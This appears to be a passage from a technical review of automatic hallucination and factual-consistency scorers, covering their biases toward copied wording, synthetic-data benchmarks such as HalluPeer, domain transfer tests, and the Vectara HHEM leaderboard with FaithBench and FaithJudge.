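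On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

Such differences distort estimates of how often a system makes errors. The table shows the results for one summariser in TofuEval-MediaSum. The last column gives each scorer's balanced accuracy on the whole dataset.

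| Judge | Claims unsupported | Summaries with an unsupported claim | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% | 68.5 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% | 72.1 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% | 68.4 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 31.4% | 78.8% | 68.8 |

A researcher using GPT-4-turbo would conclude that four in five summaries were free of errors, while one using MiniCheck-RBTA would conclude that only one in five was. GPT-4-turbo underestimated the error rate here but overestimated it in RAGTruth's answers to search questions, so correcting its estimate on a new dataset requires labels from that dataset.

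The mistakes also affect some systems more than others. In those answers, annotators found 0.6% of GPT-4's claims unsupported and 3.6% of those by the largest Llama 2 model, a difference of 3 points. MiniCheck-7B flagged 4.3% and 26.2%, a difference of almost 22 points. GPT-4-turbo also flagged many more of Llama's claims than the annotators had, so the annotators may have missed some errors, or something about Llama's style may lead both scorers to flag supported claims.

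Godbole and Jia also checked pairs of systems for statistically significant differences in error rate. On average, GPT-4-turbo misjudged about 26% of the pairs and MiniCheck-7B about 20%. In almost all of these cases, the scorers missed a real difference or found one where the human labels showed none. In one case, MiniCheck-RBTA reversed a significant difference.

A few labels can reduce the distortion. Godbole and Jia used the human labels for one system in RAGTruth to set MiniCheck-7B's threshold so that its estimated error rate for that system matched the labels. For the other five systems, the average error in the estimated rate fell from 14.4 points to 3.4 on answers to search questions, and from 15.4 to 6.0 on descriptions of structured data. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy instead increased the average error to 20.2 and 19.3 points. Balanced accuracy gives rare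 unsupported claims half the weight, so it can favour a threshold that catches a few more of them but also raises many false alarms, which inflate the estimated error rate.

### Which correct claims scorers penalise

Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also appear in the context. All the scorers they plotted rejected more supported claims when this share was low, which penalised systems for rewording the source. The scorers also missed more unsupported claims when the share was high. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the most copied wording. A scorer can therefore easily miss a single wrong word in a copied sentence, such as the wrong month in "The library reopened on 4 March".

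Scorers that process a document in chunks also give lower scores to claims that draw on distant parts of it. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 tokens. On WiCE documents longer than 500 words, chunking reduced the share of supported claims the model accepted from 84.4% to 63.3%. The share of unsupported claims it rejected rose only from 86.5% to 90.6%. Both runs used the same model, so the chunking must have caused the difference.

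These results assume the human labels are correct, but the ClearFacts audit gives reason to doubt them, especially for ExpertQA. If annotators also overlook errors in copied text, the scorers perform even worse on that text than measured.

### How a shortcut survives a benchmark

The table uses invented figures to compare two hypothetical scorers. One has learned to accept a claim whenever most of its word pairs appear in the context, regardless of meaning. The other is a careful scorer that is right 85% of the time on every kind of claim.

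| Data | Supported claims with high overlap | Unsupported claims with high overlap | Shortcut's balanced accuracy | Careful scorer's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic training data | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Benchmark with the same pattern | 90% | 10% | 90% | 85% |
| Copied text with small errors | 90% | 70% | 60% | 85% |
| Pairs edited to have equal overlap | 90% | 90% | 50% | 85% |

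Scorers learn in training to rely on a claim's overlap with the source because overlap predicts the labels. Overlap also predicts the benchmark's labels, so a scorer that relies on it ranks above one that checks whether the source supports the claim. Using new articles, human labels or more datasets doesn't help if unsupported claims still tend to have low overlap. The weakness appears only in tests where overlap doesn't predict support.

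Real data could easily share this pattern. A summariser that invents material usually introduces new words. In REVEAL and FactCheck-GPT, language models wrote the claims before anyone looked for evidence, so many unsupported claims probably share few words with their contexts. MiniCheck's training procedures delete sentences from the context, which often removes words that the context shares with the claim. The surface-feature classifier offers more direct evidence, since what it learned from some human-labelled datasets also predicted the labels in others.

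### Trained scorers and prompted models on the same tests

The prompted models were not clearly more accurate than the trained scorers. In the earlier version of Ramprasad and Wallace's paper, GPT-4 had a slightly lower AUC than AlignScore on all three kinds of summary. On Godbole and Jia's 14 datasets, GPT-4-turbo averaged 76.9 and MiniCheck-7B averaged 76.7. GPT-4-turbo was more lenient. On average, it missed 34% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 12% of supported ones, while MiniCheck-7B missed 31% and wrongly rejected 16%.

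Prompting did help with edited text. Ramprasad and Wallace found that the prompted model was the only one of the six that consistently distinguished corrections from harmless edits, though it was somewhat sensitive to negation. It also resisted the added phrases. However, they had taken the main phrase from summaries that the scorers had already scored highly, and a separate search aimed at the prompted model might find phrases that work on it.

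The evidence on how well scorers rank systems is mixed. Godbole and Jia compared each scorer's ranking with the annotators' ranking on six datasets with six systems each. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

| Scorer | Average balanced accuracy, 14 datasets | Average tau, six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 76.9 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.2 | 0.80 |
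| AlignScore | 70.5 | 0.71 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 73.3 | 0.69 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 76.7 | 0.67 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 72.8 | 0.64 |

GPT-3.5 ranked the systems better than MiniCheck-7B did, although its balanced accuracy was 4.5 points lower. But with six systems, a difference of 0.13 in tau means one more pair in the wrong order. GPT-4-turbo did worse than MiniCheck-7B on the other measure, significant differences between pairs. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) covered more systems (37 language models on four datasets) and found that evaluation with GPT-4 gave the best overall results, while metrics in general often failed to match human judgement.

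A prompted model may judge a claim by what it already knows rather than by the source text. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini on Wikipedia articles and on altered versions that supported false claims. With an altered article, the model should rate the false but supported claim above the true but unsupported one. It got the order wrong in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the original articles. They didn't run this test on the trained scorers, which may have the same problem because they also start from models trained on large amounts of text.

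### Training data, model or task

Synthetic training data can't be the only reason scorers favour copied wording, because the GPT models show the same tendency and weren't trained on context-claim pairs for these tests. Their tendency could come from their general training or from the task itself, since paraphrases take more work to check. Comparing AlignScore, MiniCheck-FT5 and UniEval doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because they also differ in their base models and in how they combine scores.

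AlignScore and MiniCheck-RBTA are a better pair to compare, because MiniCheck-RBTA is AlignScore trained further on 14,000 synthetic pairs. In Godbole and Jia's results, AlignScore missed 37.3% of unsupported claims on average and MiniCheck-RBTA missed 24.4%, but MiniCheck-RBTA wrongly rejected more supported claims (29.0%, up from 21.6%). The added data probably made the scorer stricter. Some of the change may only reflect where its scores fall relative to the 0.5 cutoff, and the averages don't show whether it relies less on copied wording.

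The response to negation is similarly unexplained. MiniCheck-FT5's training data includes ANLI, an NLI dataset, and people writing contradictions for such datasets can do so by adding "not". The model may therefore have learned to treat negation as a sign of inconsistency. But the prompted model also reacted to negation, and the edited sentences are clumsy enough to confuse a careful reader. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with and without the ANLI examples, then repeating the test on the edited sentences.

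## HalluPeer and other tests in specialised fields

Machine-made training data would be especially useful in specialised fields, where human labels cost the most because only an expert can check a claim. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) made such data for scientific peer reviews in *HalluPeer*. They also collected a small set of errors that real reviewers had made, which can be compared directly with the injected ones.

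### How HalluPeer injects errors

In HalluPeer, the context is a paper submitted to a conference, and the claims are sentences from a review of that paper. Opinions, such as a complaint that the paper is dull, don't count as unsupported.

Lin and colleagues began with nine broad kinds of error, including wrong numbers, swapped names and exaggeration. Three language models divided these into narrower types, and experts merged the ones that overlapped. The final list has 205 types, such as giving the wrong year for a cited work.

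The reviews come from ICLR and NeurIPS, two machine-learning conferences. Lin and colleagues used only reviews whose main points matched the meta-review, which sums up a paper's reviews, because these were less likely to contain mistakes already. The language model Qwen3-32B then rewrote sentences to contain an error of a suitable type. For example, it might change "The method beats both baselines on three datasets" to say "five datasets".

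Qwen3-32B also discarded any rewritten sentence that it judged to mean the same as the original. This check doesn't use the paper, so the paper may still support some of the altered sentences. For example, a criticism that the model has made broader may be just as true.

The table shows accuracy on NeurIPS 2024 reviews. About half of the reviews and a third of the single sentences contain an injected error.

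| Detector | Whole reviews | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a scorer from the company Vectara | 51% | 64% |
| RefChecker, with a checker based on AlignScore | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 63% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 90% | 94% |

The two ready-made scorers did no better than guessing on whole reviews. They worked from passages that a keyword search had picked from the paper, so the search may have caused some of their mistakes. Training on HalluPeer helped greatly, but the same procedure produced the errors in both the training and test data.

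### Errors injected by other models

Qwen3-32B wrote all the training errors, so the detector could have learned to recognise that model's phrasing. To test this, Lin and colleagues used two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, to inject errors into the test reviews. F1 fell by at most 2.0 points on Mistral's errors and rose by up to 1.9 on Llama's, so the detector evidently doesn't depend on Qwen's phrasing.

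In all of these test sets, a language model wrote the unsupported sentences and people wrote the supported ones, so a detector could score well by recognising habits that language models share. *Lost in Speech* (2026) checked for this problem in two detectors of false Russian-language content. When the researchers rewrote truthful articles without changing any facts, the share that one detector flagged rose from 35.2% to 100%. The other flagged 58.6% of the rewritten articles but 89.3% of the synthetic hallucinations, so it had learned something about the content too. HalluPeer would need a similar control, with supported sentences that a model has reworded. FactCC's training data included such sentences, produced by back-translation.

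Switching generators also doesn't change the kinds of error. Mistral and Llama followed the same list of error types and altered individual sentences, whereas a real reviewer may misunderstand a whole argument. Belikova and Rykov (2026) make the same distinction between synthetic and natural errors in *Mycelium*, and warn that success on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

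### Twenty authentic errors

For the test on authentic errors, two experts compared 1,161 NeurIPS 2024 reviews with the reviewed papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations. The detectors had trained only on altered ICLR reviews, so this mainly tests error shift. Text shift between the two conferences seems to matter little, since detectors trained on one did about as well on altered reviews from the other.

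The trained Qwen3-32B flagged all 20 reviews that contained a hallucination. It also flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews without one, a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Of its 272 flags, 20 were correct, a precision of 7.4%.

| Detector | Found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on HalluPeer | 20 | 252 | 7.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5.3% | 82.7% |
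| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5.1% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85.0% | 92.4% |

The most important difference between the trained detector and Claude Opus 4.7 is how often their flags are wrong. About 93% of the detector's flags are wrong, compared with 15% of Claude's, even though their balanced accuracy differs by less than four points.

Precision is so low because errors are rare. It depends on the share of reviews that contain an error, *p*:

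precision = *p* × share of errors found / (*p* × share of errors found + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

The same detector's precision would be 82% if half of the reviews contained an error, as in the synthetic test, and 33% if 10% did. At the actual rate of 1.7%, it is 7.4%. For half of its flags to be right, the detector could raise only 20 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. *HalluScan* (2026) found a similar effect when it applied thresholds from one subject to another. Thresholds set where hallucinations were common gave an F1 of 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 2.5% of the answers were hallucinated. Flagging every answer would have given 0.05.

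With only 20 cases, the detection rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is 83% to 100% for finding all 20 cases, and 62% to 97% for Claude's 17. The interval for the trained detector's precision is about 5% to 11%, so we can be confident that most of its flags are wrong.

Training helped Qwen3-32B most clearly by reducing its false alarms from 337 to 252. Lin and colleagues say that training substantially improved the detection rate, but the untrained model had missed only one hallucination. After training, the smaller Qwen2.5-7B found 16 hallucinations, up from 14, and raised 264 false alarms, down from 388.

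Some of the false alarms could be real errors that the experts overlooked, but a separate check suggests that few are. Lin and colleagues ran a detector on 13,803 reviews and had experts inspect 200 of its flags. Only 11 were right. In one of the genuine errors, a reviewer named the wrong version of a language model, and in another, a reviewer wrote that a method minimises a quantity it maximises. Some of the false alarms were sentences that repeated the reviewed paper's own exaggerated claims, and these should pass under the definition of support.

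The detector also had a higher false-positive rate on authentic reviews than on HalluPeer's own test set, where its precision and recall imply a rate of about 13%. One likely reason is that the test set contains only reviews that agreed with the meta-review. Ordinary reviews are more varied, and the detector's training data included few like them.

Lin and colleagues propose using the detector as a first filter, with a person or a stronger model checking the reviews it flags. This would cut the number of reviews to read from 1,161 to 272. But if Claude did the checking and gave the same verdicts as before, it would still miss the three hallucinations it missed the first time, so the filter would save money without finding more errors.

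### Health claims

*Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) added synthetic examples to human-labelled ones. A language model summarised each document, split the summary into single facts and marked which sentences of the document supported each fact. A program then drew a random share of the document's sentences as the context and one fact as the claim. The label was "true" if at least one of the drawn sentences supported the fact.

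They tried ten shares, from 10% to 100% of the sentences, and highlighted the best result. On PubHealth, a set of health claims checked by journalists, the best F1 was 0.014 to 0.019 higher than without synthetic data, depending on the size of the training set. On SciFact, the gain was 0.049 in the abstract and 0.051 in the results table.

These gains are overstated because Zhang and colleagues used the test results to pick the best share of synthetic data. On PubHealth, only 13 of the 30 runs with synthetic data beat the matching run without it. Averaged over the ten shares, F1 fell by almost 0.01 with the two smaller training sets and rose by 0.003 with the largest.

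The gain on SciFact is misleading for another reason. The test set has 216 true claims and 122 false ones, and the published precision and recall fit an F1 calculated for the true claims. On that reading, balanced accuracy went down:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled only | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.741 | 61% |
| With synthetic data, all sentences kept | 0.666 | 0.979 | 0.792 | 56% |
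| No model, every claim accepted | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.780 | 50% |

The scorer learned from the synthetic data to accept nearly everything. When the context keeps all of a document's sentences, it supports almost every fact in the summary, so nearly all the synthetic labels are "true".

In this experiment, these examples added little when some human labels from the field were already available. The experiment doesn't test any of the three shifts directly, because the training and test claims come from the same datasets.

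### Medical text and what counts as an error

Medical tests often involve labelling shift, because doctors care about how serious an error is. *ReEvalMed* (2025) measured how well metrics separate clinically significant errors in medical reports from insignificant ones. AlignScore had the lowest overall score on this. Its training labels don't indicate how serious an error is for a patient, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can detect errors at all.

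Summaries for patients often explain terms that the source doesn't define, and an explanation can be correct without appearing in the source. *PlainQAFact* (2025) used two human-labelled sets of such summaries. In the first, a summary counts as non-factual if any of the added information is wrong, whether or not the rest agrees with the source. A scorer that correctly rejects everything missing from the source would lose accuracy on this set by rejecting true explanations. The second set has labels for each sentence, covering both faithfulness and factual errors.

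Experts and scorers can agree well when they answer the same question. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), three senior medical experts judged whether cited references supported 200 claims in medical guidelines written by language models. GPT-4.1, prompted to do the same, had a precision of 87.3% and a recall of 85.6% against the experts' majority verdict. The kappa was 0.79. But GPT-4.1 is a general model, so this result isn't evidence about scorers trained on synthetic data.

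### Legal opinions

Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, tested several scorers on 50 machine-written summaries of Canadian legal opinions. The opinions average 2,874 words and the summaries 208. Two legal experts rated each summary's consistency, and the study used their ratings to separate summaries with moderate or severe errors from the rest. The test therefore combines a change in the type of text with a more lenient labelling rule. The figures are AUCs, with news summaries from the same study for comparison.

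| Scorer | XSum news summaries | Legal summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 67.7 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.0 | 61.3 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.6 | 55.8 |

MiniCheck-7B was the best of the four on news and the worst on legal summaries, where it was close to chance. MiniCheck was designed for short claims, but scoring one sentence at a time didn't help MiniCheck-FT5, whose score stayed at 61.1.

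The ranking is uncertain, since each AUC from 50 summaries could easily be off by 15 points. Zhong and Litman also tried splitting the opinions by structure instead of into fixed-length chunks. With one version, the AUC of sentence-by-sentence MiniCheck-FT5 rose from 61.1 to 69.0 and AlignScore's fell from 73.5 to 59.4. These opposite effects suggest that chance plays a large part.

An older test gives similar but even weaker evidence. In *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024), SummaC's scores for summaries of legal documents had a very weak or non-significant correlation with human ratings. But even the strong correlations in that study, between 0.6 and 0.8 for ROUGE, weren't statistically significant, so the study can't rule out that SummaC is useful.

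### Other languages

*Lost in Speech* also tested its detectors on real-world items after training them only on synthetic ones, which combines error shift and text shift. The scores didn't fall. The detector that had flagged every rewritten article had a macro F1 of 0.819 on real Russian items and 0.786 on synthetic ones. In Kazakh, the figures were 0.883 and 0.863. A detector can evidently depend on traces of machine writing and still do well on a particular set of real text, so a good transfer result doesn't rule out that dependence.

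Human labels in other languages can be unreliable too. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), five annotators per language marked errors that GPT-4 had planted in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish text based on Wikipedia. On average, the annotators agreed more with GPT-4's labels than with one another. A scorer may therefore seem less accurate in a new language partly because annotators disagree about the labels.

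### Inside and outside the training datasets

*Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains* (2024) tested transfer more widely, on 22 datasets. Its models were trained on eleven existing datasets covering NLI, fact verification and summaries, most of them with human labels. Seven of the test sets come from the same datasets as the training examples. The others provide 20 results because some have several parts.

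The table gives average AUCs, calculated from the individual results. Llama is the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Flan-T5 is the 780-million-parameter version.

| Test sets | Llama, prompted | Llama, trained | Flan-T5, trained | MiniCheck-FT5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven from the training datasets | 74.5 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 79.7 |
| All 20 others | 75.3 | 75.9 | 75.7 | 75.6 |
| News summaries (8) | 75.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 70.4 |
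| Dialogue summaries (4) | 77.3 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Claims with cited or retrieved evidence (5) | 74.6 | 81.6 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| Other (3) | 73.6 | 79.2 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

Training raised Llama's average by 9.6 points on familiar datasets and by 0.6 on unfamiliar ones. One set of news summaries accounts for part of this difference. ROUGE has an AUC of 4.7 on that set, which means that inconsistent summaries almost always score higher on word overlap than consistent ones. Llama's AUC on it fell from 89.9 to 47.4 after training. Without that set, the gain on unfamiliar data is 2.9 points, still less than a third of the gain on familiar data.

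The comparison with MiniCheck-FT5 follows the same pattern. Flan-T5's overall average was two points higher, but its entire lead came from the seven familiar datasets. On the others, the two models were level, even though Flan-T5 was trained largely on human labels and MiniCheck-FT5 mostly on ANLI and synthetic pairs. The type of text mattered more, as Flan-T5 had seen no dialogue in this training and scored seven points lower than MiniCheck-FT5 on dialogue summaries.

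The split can mix all three kinds of shift, and the 20 other results differ in how closely their test data resembles the training data. For example, two of the training datasets include human-labelled XSum summaries, and three of the news results are also for XSum.

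## The Vectara leaderboard: a learned scorer used to rank language models

Vectara's hallucination leaderboard ranks language models by how often a trained scorer rejects their summaries, and companies use the ranking when they choose a model. Unlike the tests above, the leaderboard has no human labels to check the scorer's verdicts against.

Vectara sells software that answers questions from a customer's own documents. Its scorer is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), named after Simon Hughes, who led work on the first version. The leaderboard started in 2023 and covered more than 130 language models by 2025, according to Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara.

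### From article to ranking

Every model gets the same articles and the same instruction to summarise them. HHEM compares each summary with its article and returns a score from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's *hallucination rate* is the share of its summaries below that threshold. Articles that a model declines to summarise don't affect its rate. The leaderboard also lists the share of articles each model summarised, because refusing difficult articles could improve a model's position.

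In November 2025, Vectara introduced the current prompt, which requires models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. Under these rules, "The Mill Lane library was closed for nine months" would be a mistake, although many readers would infer it. But HHEM compares the summary with the passage without using the prompt, so it penalizes inferences only to the extent that its training labels did.

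### What Vectara discloses about HHEM

| Version | Base model | Training data that Vectara has named |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0 | DeBERTa | NLI data, then datasets including FEVER, VitaminC and PAWS |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | T5 | RAGTruth's training set, "among other datasets" |
| HHEM-2.3 | A newer model that can read longer texts | None |

The leaderboard now uses HHEM-2.3, a commercial model, as Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* says. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, which describes the project as of May 2026, lists the same version. It isn't clear which model came before it. Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*, a copy of the project's page from August 2025, lists the commercial HHEM-2.1, while Tamber and colleagues name the open version.

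In its model card for HHEM-1.0, Vectara calls the second group of training data summarisation datasets, but the three it names contain paraphrases and claims for fact verification. AlignScore was trained on the same three. Tamber and colleagues say that the training details for later versions are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether HHEM-2.3 was trained on human labels, machine-made examples or both, or which public test sets were not in its training data.

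Vectara compared the two latest versions on human-labelled text, dividing the data by the length of the context:

| Test | HHEM-2.1-Open | HHEM-2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries, hallucinations caught | At most 37.7% | At least 75.8% |
| TofuEval interviews, shorter contexts, balanced accuracy | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| TofuEval interviews, longer contexts, balanced accuracy | 62.6% | 78.2% |
| TofuEval council meetings, shorter contexts, balanced accuracy | 63.4% | 77.9% |
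| TofuEval council meetings, longer contexts, balanced accuracy | 78.6% | 86.0% |

The open version missed most of the hallucinated RAGTruth summaries, even though it had been trained on other examples from RAGTruth. If the earlier leaderboard's scorer was similar, many of the low hallucination rates on that leaderboard were underestimates.

### How the documents and the rates changed

The original leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mostly from CNN/Daily Mail, with a median length of 217 words. Its rates were based on the 831 that every model summarised. By August 2025, the top 25 models had rates between 0.6% and 1.9%, or roughly 5 to 16 rejected summaries each, and these differences were too small to rank them reliably.

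In November 2025, Vectara replaced these documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, from ten fields that include law, medicine and finance. It classes about half of the articles as complex, including an extract from a chip's technical manual. Vectara keeps the new set private so that developers can't train their models on it.

The table compares rates on the two sets of documents. The August 2025 figures come from the old set and the others from the new set.

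| Model | August 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | – | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.1% and 2.6% (two previews) | – | 7.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% to 4.9%, depending on reasoning effort | Over 10% | – |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | Over 10% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 12.1% |

The October figures, cited by Hobbs and Hinson, are from 22 October 2026. On that date, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, all higher than that of GPT-4.1, which was then a year and a half old.

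Vectara expected higher rates because the new articles are longer and harder. But the prompt and the scorer also changed, so the rise can't be attributed to the articles alone. A scorer that detects twice as many hallucinations would nearly double a model's rate even if the model's summaries stayed the same.

### Why newer models score worse

The leaderboard gives GPT-4.1 and the newer models the same articles and prompt, so neither can explain the gap between them. The gap is also too large to be due to chance alone. With about 7,700 articles, the margin of error is about 0.5 points for a rate of 5.6% and 0.7 points for a rate of 12.1%. Refusals could explain a little of the gap if older models skipped more of the hard articles.

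Newer models may really make more unsupported statements. When Vectara launched the new set, several models that reason before answering had rates above 10%, while the small and fast Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate. A model that reasons about an article may put its own conclusions into the summary, which the prompt forbids. But the older results don't show a consistent effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 14.3%, against 3.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly. GPT-5, however, did better with high reasoning effort (1.4%) than with minimal effort (4.9%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about the same with and without extended reasoning.

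Longer summaries could raise the share of summaries that fail even if each sentence is just as likely to be accurate, since one unsupported sentence can be enough to fail a summary. If one sentence in fifty is unsupported and the errors are independent, about 10% of five-sentence summaries and 18% of ten-sentence summaries contain an error. Summaries can be long because the limit is 20% of the article's length, which allows 2,000 words for a 10,000-word article.

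The August 2025 results offer some support for this explanation. The eleven models whose summaries averaged at least 110 words had a median rate of 11.1%, compared with 4.5% for all of the roughly 160 models. But many of those eleven were small or old models that might have done badly at any length. Length probably contributes, but it doesn't determine the ranking. Flan-T5-large averaged only 21 words and had a rate of 18.3%, while GPT-5 at high effort averaged 96 words and had a rate of 1.4%.

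The scorer could also make more errors on newer models. Scorers tend to reject supported claims that reword the source, so a model that paraphrases more would get a higher hallucination rate. Godbole and Jia's results for MiniCheck-7B suggest that a scorer can inflate one model's rate far more than another's.

Vectara's own tests are more reassuring. The balanced accuracy and recall it reports for HHEM-2.3 on the council meetings imply that the scorer wrongly flagged only 1% to 3% of supported text. False alarms would have to be several times as common on newer models' summaries to explain most of the gap. That is possible, because the RAGTruth and TofuEval summaries come from models from 2024 or earlier, and the "longer" contexts in these tests start at about 4,600 characters, far short of the longest articles on the leaderboard.

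The most likely explanation seems to be that the newer models write longer summaries, add information and draw inferences. To test this, someone would have to label a sample of summaries by GPT-4.1 and the newest models without knowing which model wrote each one.

### FaithBench: labels where detectors disagree

*FaithBench* provides human labels of this kind for an earlier generation. It takes 75 articles from the original leaderboard and has summaries of each by ten models, including GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most of the annotators were experts in detecting hallucinations. They marked each problem as *unwanted* (contradicted or unsupported), *benign* (missing from the article but supported by general knowledge) or *questionable*. By the majority's most severe label, the 750 summaries divide as follows:

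| Label | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 53% |
| Benign | 84 | 11% |
| Questionable | 67 | 9% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27% |

GPT-4o had the lowest hallucination rate and GPT-3.5 the second lowest, ahead of several newer models. So an older model can also do better when humans count the hallucinations, at least on these articles. The ranking of the ten models also depends on whether benign additions count as hallucinations. A newer model that knows more may add more true background, and so rank lower when such additions are counted.

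Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on the unwanted and consistent summaries in *FaithBench*. HHEM-2.1-Open, judging whole summaries, had a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, close to chance. It scored 76.6% on AggreFact, 64.4% on RAGTruth summaries and 69.4% on TofuEval's council meetings. The best detector on *FaithBench*, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 68.8%.

These figures understate how accurate the detectors are on ordinary summaries, because *FaithBench* uses articles on which detectors had disagreed most. The detectors used for selection included HHEM-2.1-Open, TrueTeacher and prompted GPT models. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on a summary, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such summaries is 50%, however accurate they are elsewhere. Suppose two detectors agree on 900 of 1,000 summaries and are correct on 95% of those. If each is correct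 on half of the other 100, its overall accuracy is 90.5%, but its accuracy on a test made only from the disagreements is 50%.

*FaithBench* selected whole articles, so it also includes some summaries on which the detectors agreed, which weakens the effect. Detectors that weren't used in the selection should be affected less, but the summaries will still be harder than usual for them if they make similar mistakes. Because of this selection, the 53% of summaries with unwanted hallucinations should not be read as an estimate of how often these models hallucinate in normal use.

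### FaithJudge: a judge with worked examples from the same article

Tamber and colleagues introduced FaithJudge to improve on existing detectors. It uses a language model to judge each of the ten summaries of a *FaithBench* article, showing the model the other nine with their human annotations. These mark the wrong words, the relevant part of the article and the kind of hallucination.

With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% with the best ordinary prompt to 84.0%. The judge caught 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones. With more examples, it caught more hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms. Combining several judges by majority vote didn't improve on o3-mini alone. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels from the annotators, which may explain part of the remaining disagreement.

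FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the annotators' ranking. It had six inversions, while the HHEM leaderboard's had 16. If each inversion is one pair of models in the wrong order, out of 45 pairs, Kendall's tau is 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the leaderboard. The comparison favours FaithJudge, though, because it judged the same summaries that the annotators had ranked and was given their notes on the other nine models' summaries. The leaderboard's ranking came from a much larger set of documents, on which people might have ranked the models differently.

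The method also works on other kinds of text. In RAGTruth, the examples raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% on descriptions of businesses generated from structured data, and from 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions. But FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article. The examples are useful because models summarising the same article may repeat one another's errors, so they may help less in catching a new model's unfamiliar errors. Vectara couldn't apply the method to its 7,700 private articles without paying people to annotate several summaries of each.

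### The case for ranking with a scorer

The scorer's main advantage is that it is fast and inexpensive to run. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that it takes 0.6 seconds to check a 4,096-token context on a consumer graphics card, while a method that prompts GPT-4 several times can take 35 seconds. Paying people to annotate 7,700 summaries from each new model would cost far more than either method. The scorer's speed and low cost make it possible to test new models soon after their release, on enough articles to keep sampling error small.

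A fixed scorer also applies the same standard to every model and gives repeatable results. When Vectara tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, their precision and recall had nearly swapped places compared with figures published earlier for the same prompt. Vectara suspects that OpenAI had updated the models in between. It also warns of an "echo chamber" when language models judge one another. Tamber and colleagues saw little sign of this in a small check, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked o3-mini ahead of itself and o3-mini ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first.

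### The case against

The standard stays fixed only until Vectara changes the scorer. One summary of an article about the film *Boyhood* named a director and writers whom the article didn't mention. HHEM-1.0 scored the summary 0.98 and HHEM-2.1 scored it 0.26, which changed it from supported to unsupported. Readers therefore can't tell from rates produced by different versions whether language models have improved. A language-model judge can be just as repeatable if its users keep to one version.

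The ranking can be unfair even though the same scorer is used for every model. If HHEM rejects one model's style more often than another's, adding more articles will make the unfair difference look more certain without correcting it. The leaderboard also gives no credit for a summary's usefulness. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucinations by copying the article, although the current length limit prevents it from copying all of it.

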